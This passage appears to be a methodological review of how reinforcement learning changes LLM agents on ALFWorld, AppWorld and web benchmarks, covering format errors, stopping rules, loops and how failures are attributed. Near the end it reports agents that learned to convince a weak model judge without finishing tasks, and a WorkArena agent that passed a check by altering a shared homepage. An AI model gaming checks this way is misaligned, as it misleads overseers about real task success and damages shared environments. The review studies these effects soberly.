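These are rough estimates. ALFWorld's success rate before training is higher than its completion rate, which is impossible if a success requires a submitted answer and both figures come from the same attempts. The two figures may come from different runs, or the game may count a success without a submission. The same mismatch could affect the other rows less visibly.

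The training also directly rewarded finishing. An attempt that ended abnormally, for instance by exceeding the maximum number of rounds, scored −0.2, while a completed attempt with a wrong answer scored 0. An agent could therefore score higher just by submitting a guess before it ran out of rounds.

In ALFWorld, 68% of the untrained model's attempts hit the limit, and another 25% ended in some other way. Zhang and colleagues describe one task, putting a saltshaker in a drawer, that the untrained model failed four times and the trained model solved four times. The untrained model often tried to act without calling the required tool, and it kept searching the cabinets. The trained model called the tool correctly and looked on the countertops first. It improved in both format and search on this task, but the paper doesn't measure how much each contributed across all tasks.

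### Choosing tools and checking work

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. They fine-tuned it, then trained it with GRPO on everyday office tasks such as reading email and updating help-desk tickets. To see what RL had added, they compared 100 trajectories from before RL with 100 from after.

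In a simple harness called ZeroClaw, the general-purpose shell's share of tool calls fell from 22.6% to 13.9% after training, and the agent used dedicated tools more. The share also fell among successful attempts alone, from 13.2% to 5.6%, so the agent's choice of tools changed. Because successful attempts used the shell less, the rise in the success rate from 44.5% to 48.5% would also have lowered the shell's overall share, but by less than one point if successful and failed attempts contain equally many calls.

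This change probably explains little of the much larger gain in another harness, Codex, where success rose from 21.1% to 32.5%. The agent there has to call the benchmark's special tools through the shell, so it couldn't have switched from the shell to those tools in the same way.

Yu and colleagues measured several broader abilities in Codex, including these:

- *Format robustness* is the share of attempts that don't end because of a malformed call.
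- *Self-verification* is the share of changes after which the agent reads back data from the same service.
- *Tool coverage* is the share of attempts that use every required service, on tasks that need at least three.
- *Error recovery* is success after an error, counting only failed commands as errors.

RL improved error recovery, self-verification and tool coverage, but recovery remained the weakest ability measured. Yu and colleagues suggest that it may need dedicated training. They may be right, but their definition also makes a high recovery score harder to achieve. An agent gets credit for recovery only if it solves the task, while it can verify all its changes and use every required service without solving any. With an overall success rate of 32.5%, a low recovery score is almost inevitable. Comparing that score with the success rate in error-free attempts would be more informative.

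### Two studies on AppWorld

In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, an early study, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) compared an agent's behavior before and after RL. They introduced LOOP, a version of PPO that compares each attempt with the others at the same task and needs no critic, and used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld. After training, the agent consulted the documentation for an app's functions more often, made fewer unwarranted assumptions, and recovered better from setbacks.

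Reading the documentation first is a sensible plan, but it also gives the agent the right argument names, so it could raise the score through better planning, more valid calls, or both.

The LOOP agent solved 72.6% of AppWorld's standard test tasks. Pu and colleagues reached 86.9% with Qwen3-14B, a model less than half the size. Their reward depended only on whether the final state passed every test, while LOOP gave partial credit. They also kept the hardest training tasks, which the LOOP team had left out, and had their agent attempt each task 32 times in every round. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered their agent's score by 6.0 points, and reducing the attempts to 8 lowered it by 16.4. They trained each variant only once. The two studies also started from different generations of Qwen models, so the 14.3-point difference between them can't be attributed to training methods alone.

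Pu and colleagues don't count behaviors, so we can't tell whether their agent reads the documentation more often than the LOOP agent did. They do test whether the untrained model failed mainly because it had too few turns and too little context. With 50 turns, the untrained model solved 22.8% of the tasks and the trained one 79.5%. With 100 turns and nearly twice the context, the figures were 32.4% and 83.2%. The larger budget raised the untrained model's score by less than 10 points, compared with the original 57-point gap. Some of that gain may be due to the lower temperature used in the 100-turn tests.

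Their experience is also a reason to read failed trajectories carefully. Before they made the AppWorld server more reliable, similar training runs stalled at about 47%. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73% to 74%. When a server crashes or corrupts its data, the agent can appear to have given up or misread its task. Researchers should remove such attempts before comparing behaviors, but only if the agent didn't cause the fault. An agent can crash a server with an infinite loop, and removing that attempt would hide the agent's mistake.

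### Which behaviors cause the gain

A behavior can become more common after training without helping the agent succeed, because GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt. The behavior may also be a result of success. An agent that solves more tasks will mark more of them as complete, but calling the completion function earlier wouldn't make it solve more. Longer attempts also contain more tool calls, errors and corrections, so all three can rise together even if only one of them contributes to success.

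Researchers can test whether a behavior matters by suppressing it in both models and measuring how much of the gain remains. In the coding run, they could cap every attempt at 31 tool calls, the starting model's average. The trained model leads by 14 points without a cap. If it still led by 14 with the cap, the extra calls would be a by-product. If its lead shrank to 4, about 10 points of the gain would depend on being able to make those calls. Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in their turn-limit tests.

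Researchers have to suppress the action rather than the words. If they stop the model from writing "wait", it may write "actually" instead and still correct the mistake. To test self-verification, they could block the agent from reading back data it has just written, while still letting it read other data.

A large drop after a ban doesn't prove that the behavior taught the model anything new, because a ban can also hurt performance by interrupting a familiar routine, as it probably did for the image model that had learned to zoom. Researchers should therefore also encourage the behavior in the untrained model, for example by instructing it to check every change. If the untrained model then improves as much as it did with RL, a better prompt could replace much of the training. If it doesn't improve, the behavior may help only in combination with other skills, such as knowing what to do when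 a check fails.

The behavior can also be discouraged during training, which takes more compute but tests whether RL could have reached the same score in another way. Capping a finished model shows only what that model relies on. An agent trained with at most 31 calls might have learned to use them better.

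## Web agents: where format, loops and choices enter the score

To complete a task, a web agent has to write actions that the harness can read, point them at the right part of the page, stop at the right moment and word its answer the way a checker expects. It can fail because of an error in any of these steps, as well as because of a bad choice. The trained agents in this section have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

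### From a click to a score

In a common text-based setup, the harness numbers the elements on a page and the agent refers to them by number, so `click [232]` might open the "Forums" link. An action without a number is invalid, but one with the wrong number can be valid and still do nothing.

Xi and colleagues show an untrained model trying to subscribe to a trending post on a forum about Pittsburgh. The model reached the right forum and tried to open a post, but it clicked element 4739, which was a line of comment text rather than a link. The harness returned "Nothing changed", and the model kept clicking the same text until the attempt ended, 12 clicks in all. Opening a post was a reasonable step and the syntax was correct, but the model had referred to the wrong element.

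In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) measured how often an agent's action matches its stated intention. They tested two agents based on GPT-4o-mini, without any RL, on WebArena. The action matched in 82% of steps for the agent that decides one step at a time, and in 89% for the agent that first writes a full plan.

At the end of an attempt, WebArena applies one of three checks, depending on the task:

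- *String match* compares the agent's final answer with the expected text.
- *URL match* compares the address of the page where the agent finishes with a reference address.
- *Program execution* runs a script that inspects the content or settings the agent was supposed to change.

An agent can fail each check for a different reason. If the question is which US states border Connecticut, an agent that names only Massachusetts scores zero, the same as one that names none. An agent that finds the right page but then moves to another fails a URL match. The script in the third check doesn't evaluate the agent's wording, so an agent can describe its work badly and still pass.

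We can use existing results to test whether better-worded answers explain the gain from RL. Better wording can raise the score only on tasks that use a string match. If RL raises scores on the other tasks just as much, wording probably explains little of the gain.

### How a stopping rule turns a format fault into a failure

In Shahnovsky and Dror's experiments, the harness ends an attempt when the agent has taken 30 actions, repeated the same action more than three times on the same observation, or written three invalid actions in a row.

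Suppose a shopping agent has found the right product and needs one more click. It leaves out the element number, and the harness rejects the action. The page stays the same, so the next prompt is nearly the same, and the agent makes the same mistake twice more. The attempt ends with a score of zero, although every choice was right and the agent may have had 20 actions left.

The damage depends less on how many actions are invalid than on whether they occur in a row. Suppose about 10% of an agent's actions are invalid. If these errors are independent, the rule ends about 2.5% of 30-action attempts. If each invalid action has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the rule ends about 31%. A 50% chance is realistic for a small model, since about half of Qwen3-4B's invalid actions on ALFWorld were immediate repeats, both after SFT and after a short GRPO run.

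If RL lowered that chance from 50% to 10%, the rule would end only about 1.5% of attempts, even if the agent made a first mistake as often as before. Different teams might call this gain better formatting, better error recovery or fewer loops.

The rule also affects how much looping researchers see. It would have stopped the model on the Pittsburgh forum after four or five clicks instead of 12, but the score would still have been zero.

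### What RL added to WebAgent-R1

Wei and colleagues' agent, WebAgent-R1, reads pages as HTML text and takes one action per turn. To save space, the harness replaces earlier pages in the prompt with a short placeholder but keeps the full list of actions. The SFT trajectories came from hand-written scripts that solve the tasks, so SFT taught the agent both the action syntax and workable routes through each site. For RL, the researchers used the 647 WebArena tasks outside the 165-task WebArena-Lite test set, and WebArena's own checks gave a reward of 1 or 0.

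These are the success rates of the 3-billion-parameter agent by website, in percent:

| | Forum | GitLab | Store management | Map | Shopping | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 5.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| SFT | 42.1 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 26.9 | 11.1 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 26.3 | 53.3 | 48.6 | 26.9 | 24.4 | 33.9 |

The overall rates correspond to 33 solved tasks after SFT and 56 after RL. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference (*p* ≈ 0.004 in an unpaired test). The site percentages are consistent with gains of 11 tasks on GitLab, 9 in store management and 6 in shopping, no change on the map, and a loss of 3 on the forum.

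All five sites use the same action syntax, so if RL had mainly repaired syntax, we would expect some gain on each. The pattern fits better with the agent learning to navigate particular sites, especially GitLab and the store's management pages. This is only moderate evidence, because the forum and the map have few test tasks (about 19 and 26), and the agent may have made more format errors on some sites than on others.

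Wei and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8.5% to 44.8%. They began RL from a checkpoint released by the developers of WebRL, an earlier training method that used extra tasks generated by GPT-4, so the increase can't be credited to their method alone. If that checkpoint is the model behind WebRL's own score of 42.4%, the additional RL gained 2.4 points, or four tasks.

### Reinforcement learning without imitation first

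When Wei and colleagues applied RL to the untrained 3-billion-parameter model without SFT, its success rate fell slightly below 6.1%. They suggest that the model often wrote incomplete actions, such as ones missing a required argument, and so almost never earned a reward to learn from. That is plausible, but they don't count these errors.

Other teams have tried RL alone. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on MiniWoB++, a set of short exercises such as picking a date, and on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software. Xi and colleagues tested their agents on 50 WebArena tasks.

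| Study | Benchmark | Model | Before | After RL alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | slightly lower |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | WorkArena | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Xi and colleagues | WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Xi and colleagues | WebArena | Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | MiniWoB++ | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 43.5% |

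RL alone clearly helped the model that already solved almost 30% of its tasks. Results are mixed for models that began at 10% or below. Xi and colleagues' gains on WebArena are 4 more solved tasks out of 50 for the smaller model and about 6 for the larger one, and either gain could be due to chance. The larger model's score of 9.8% also fits 4 successes in 41 tasks rather than 50, so it may not have been tested on the same tasks before and after training.

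An untrained model may score low because its actions are badly formatted or because it chooses the wrong ones. Repairing the format of its actions, as in the tests for tool calls, would show how much of the low score is due to format.

Vattikonda and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this point. They compared 1,370 training configurations, some of which showed the agent an error message after each invalid action. The messages helped when RL began from the untrained model but not when it began after SFT. The researchers think SFT had already removed many common errors. If so, much of the improvement in valid output came from imitation, and RL after SFT must have raised scores mostly in other ways.

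Those later gains were larger on familiar kinds of tasks. On kinds of tasks the agent had practiced, but with new details, RL after SFT raised success from 55.2% to 67.2% on MiniWoB++ and from 28.4% to 35.4% on WorkArena. On kinds of tasks it had never seen, success rose from 56.7% to 63.3% on MiniWoB++ and from 26.4% to 28.8% on WorkArena, though the WorkArena difference is within the margin of error.

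### Stopping too early

Wei and colleagues divide RL training into three phases. In the first, the reward, the amount of text per attempt and the number of interactions with the website all rose quickly. In the second, the reward leveled off while the number of interactions fell. In the third, the reward and the amount of text rose modestly again, and the number of interactions stayed stable.

The early rise in interactions may mean that the agent was learning not to quit too soon. An experiment with prompts shows how much this can matter. Wei and colleagues compared a prompt that told untrained models to think before each action with one that didn't:

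| Model | Success | Interactions per attempt | Tokens per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2% → 6.1% | 6 → 17 | 139 → 142 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% → 8.5% | 7 → 11 | 43 → 39 |
| o4-mini | 15.9% → 36.9% | 5 → 10 | 56 → 57 |

The responses stayed about the same length, but the models interacted for more turns and succeeded about twice as often. The extra turns may not explain the whole gain, because the thinking may also have improved the models' choices. Still, an RL-trained agent could make a similar gain just by being less ready to declare itself finished. Forcing both checkpoints to continue for a minimum number of turns would test this.

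A model that reasons better before RL can also gain less from it. When Wei and colleagues put longer reasoning into the SFT examples, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% with ordinary examples. RL then raised its score to only 30.3%, while the model trained on ordinary examples reached 33.9%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the longer examples made the model's reasoning more rigid, so it explored less during RL.

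### A penalty for broken actions

A reward can also target format directly. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads screenshots, on live websites. They fine-tuned it on 412 successful attempts by a much larger model and then ran GRPO on about 2,200 tasks. The reward for an attempt is:

- −1 if it ends because of repeated format errors
- 0 if it fails the format check, which requires a tag that closes the reasoning and a tool call that the harness can parse
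- otherwise 1 or 0, according to another model's verdict on whether the agent completed the task

The agent must also end the attempt by calling a tool named `done` with its final answer. If it runs out of steps first, it gets 0 and the judge doesn't evaluate the attempt. An agent that puts the right sofa in the cart but doesn't call `done` in time scores no higher than one that buys the wrong sofa.

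The −1 for format errors lets the model learn format even from tasks it can't solve. Yang and colleagues use groups of five attempts. If four fail without format errors and one ends because of them, the mean reward is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The four then get an advantage of +0.5 and the other gets −2, so training reinforces four failed attempts because the harness could parse their output. If only success were rewarded, all five would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

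The table shows success rates on three benchmarks of live websites. WebVoyager covers popular sites, Online-Mind2Web has longer tasks on 136 sites, and DeepShop has shopping tasks with several requirements.

| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| SFT | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| SFT, then RL | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |

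RL added 16.4 points on average, but no ablation removes the format penalty, so it is unclear how much of this gain depended on it. RL also worked without SFT, since this model could already solve many tasks, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web stayed about 10 points lower than with SFT throughout training. The difference was greatest on the hardest tasks, where RL added 22.3 points after SFT and only 2.3 without it.

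Other ablations show how much the agent relies on feedback from the harness. After each action, the harness compares the page before and after and writes a short message, for example that a click led to no visible navigation or that a field's text differs from what the agent typed. Agents trained without these messages scored 5 to 8 points lower. These messages alone don't prevent loops. The model on the Pittsburgh forum kept clicking even though it read "Nothing changed" each time.

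Removing the agent's earlier reasoning from the prompt lowered scores more, by 14.6 points on WebVoyager, 23.7 on Online-Mind2Web and 8.6 on DeepShop. Yang and colleagues think the reasoning serves as a memory of the plan and of what the agent has already tried. Adding a second recent screenshot did not consistently help.

The choice of judge also affects what the agent learns. When Yang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge without training it for the job, the agent's rewards rose higher than with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but it succeeded much less often in separate evaluations. The agent had learned to convince the judge without completing the tasks. This didn't happen when they trained a judge of the same size on GPT-4.1's verdicts.

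### Shorter attempts with longer responses

Over the first 80 rounds of RL, the average attempt on Online-Mind2Web shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9, while the responses at each step became longer. Yang and colleagues searched the responses for phrases that suggest particular kinds of reasoning. The share of steps in which the agent diagnosed an obstacle, such as a human-verification test, rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, and the share in which it summarized what it had tried rose from 14.5% to 21.4%.

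They interpret this as RL expanding the model's reasoning at important steps. These steps became longer, but their number didn't increase. Multiplying the shares by the number of steps gives about two diagnoses and two summaries per attempt, both before and after training. Their shares rose because attempts contained fewer steps of other kinds.

The steps that disappeared could have been repeated clicks, detours or pointless scrolling. Successful attempts also tend to end sooner, so a higher success rate alone would shorten the average attempt. Comparing only the tasks that both checkpoints solved would show whether the trained agent needs fewer steps.

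### Faults that remain

Yang and colleagues read 100 failed attempts on Online-Mind2Web and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Blocked access, pages that didn't load and other website problems | 51 |
| Reasoning, missing knowledge or overlooked requirements | 27 |
| Misread pages and clicks on the wrong element | 13 |
| Unclear tasks or errors by the judge | 9 |

Malformed actions have no category of their own. Better behavior by the agent might have prevented the 40 failures in the second and third rows, where overlooked requirements and similar faults outnumber wrong clicks by two to one. The sample pools several checkpoints from the project, so it can't show how the mix of failures changed during training. The researchers also collected it without the paid browser service they used for the main results. That service solves the tests that websites use to block automated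 visitors, so website problems are probably less common in the main results.

One attempt, printed in full, shows how an agent can fail even when all its actions are valid. The task was to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. The agent searched for dentists, applied the rating filter and named the nearest result. But it never changed the search location, which was set to Quincy, a town elsewhere in Washington state.

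Vattikonda and colleagues describe three common faults in their agents, without counting them. The agents repeated actions over several steps, often restating the same thoughts. They misused page controls, for example trying to type "True" into a checkbox instead of clicking it. They also tried to use elements that appeared in the text version of a page but were not visible on screen without scrolling. The checkbox error is hard to classify because the action has valid syntax and the right purpose but is impossible for that element.

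Some of their agents also found shortcuts that passed the benchmark's check. When asked to order hardware in WorkArena, one agent added an order-form link to its homepage instead of going through the catalogue. The change remained during later attempts and caused other agents to fail. Unless researchers reset the websites between attempts, a before-and-after comparison can include failures that neither checkpoint caused.

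An agent can also take unnecessary actions after RL training. Xi and colleagues show two attempts in which their trained agent reached the right website but then clicked, hovered and scrolled without extracting the information it needed. In another attempt, the agent hit a "Page not found" error, went back, found the Pittsburgh forum through the search box and subscribed. We can't tell from a few selected examples whether unnecessary actions became more or less common with training.

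### Deciding which fault caused a failure

Many failed attempts contain several faults, and a study's conclusion can depend on its rule for choosing among them. Suppose an agent must buy the cheapest kettle with at least four stars. It leaves the element number out of a click and corrects this on the next turn. It then sorts the kettles by rating instead of price and never notices. Finally, it clicks a disabled "next" button until the harness stops the attempt.

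The agent's first fault was a format error, but it recovered. Its first *unrecovered* fault was a bad choice of sort order, and its last fault was the loop.

Here is an invented set of 100 failed attempts, leaving out any faults that the agent corrected:

| Attempts | What happened | First unrecovered fault | Last fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Clicked text that wasn't a link, and repeated the click until stopped | Element | Loop |
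| 20 | Opened the wrong category, then went back and forth between its pages until stopped | Choice | Loop |
| 18 | Overlooked a requirement and bought the wrong product | Choice | Choice |
| 12 | Opened the wrong category, then wrote three invalid actions in a row | Choice | Format |
| 10 | Wrote three invalid actions in a row on the right page | Format | Format |
| 10 | Found the answer but worded it in a way that the checker rejected | Answer | Answer |

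The two rules give very different totals:

| Fault | By first unrecovered fault | By last fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | 50 | 18 |
| Element | 30 | 0 |
| Format | 10 | 22 |
| Answer | 10 | 10 |
| Loop | 0 | 50 |

If we classify failures by their last fault, loops are the main problem and format errors come second. But half of the failures began with a bad choice and none with a loop, if we instead count the first fault from which the agent didn't recover. The last fault is often whatever triggered the stopping rule, so a different harness could change the last-fault totals without any change in the agent.

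The rule also affects what training appears to achieve. Suppose RL teaches the agent to submit a guess instead of looping, but all the guesses are wrong, so all 100 attempts still fail. Counting failures by the last fault makes this look like a major improvement, because the 50 loops disappear, while counting by the first unrecovered fault shows no change.

The first unrecovered fault is usually the better guide to what went wrong, but correcting it might not be enough. The 12 agents that opened the wrong category and then wrote invalid actions might also have written invalid actions in the right category. Researchers can check by restarting an attempt just before the fault, correcting that one action and letting the agent continue. Repeating this several times from each point would show how often the correction leads to success.

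Before-and-after comparisons also need the number of faults per 100 attempts, because a fault's share of failures can rise even when the fault becomes less common. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts fail before training, 40 of them because of bad choices, and 50 of 100 fail afterwards, 30 of them because of bad choices. Bad choices rise from 50% to 60% of failures, although they cause a quarter fewer failures than before.
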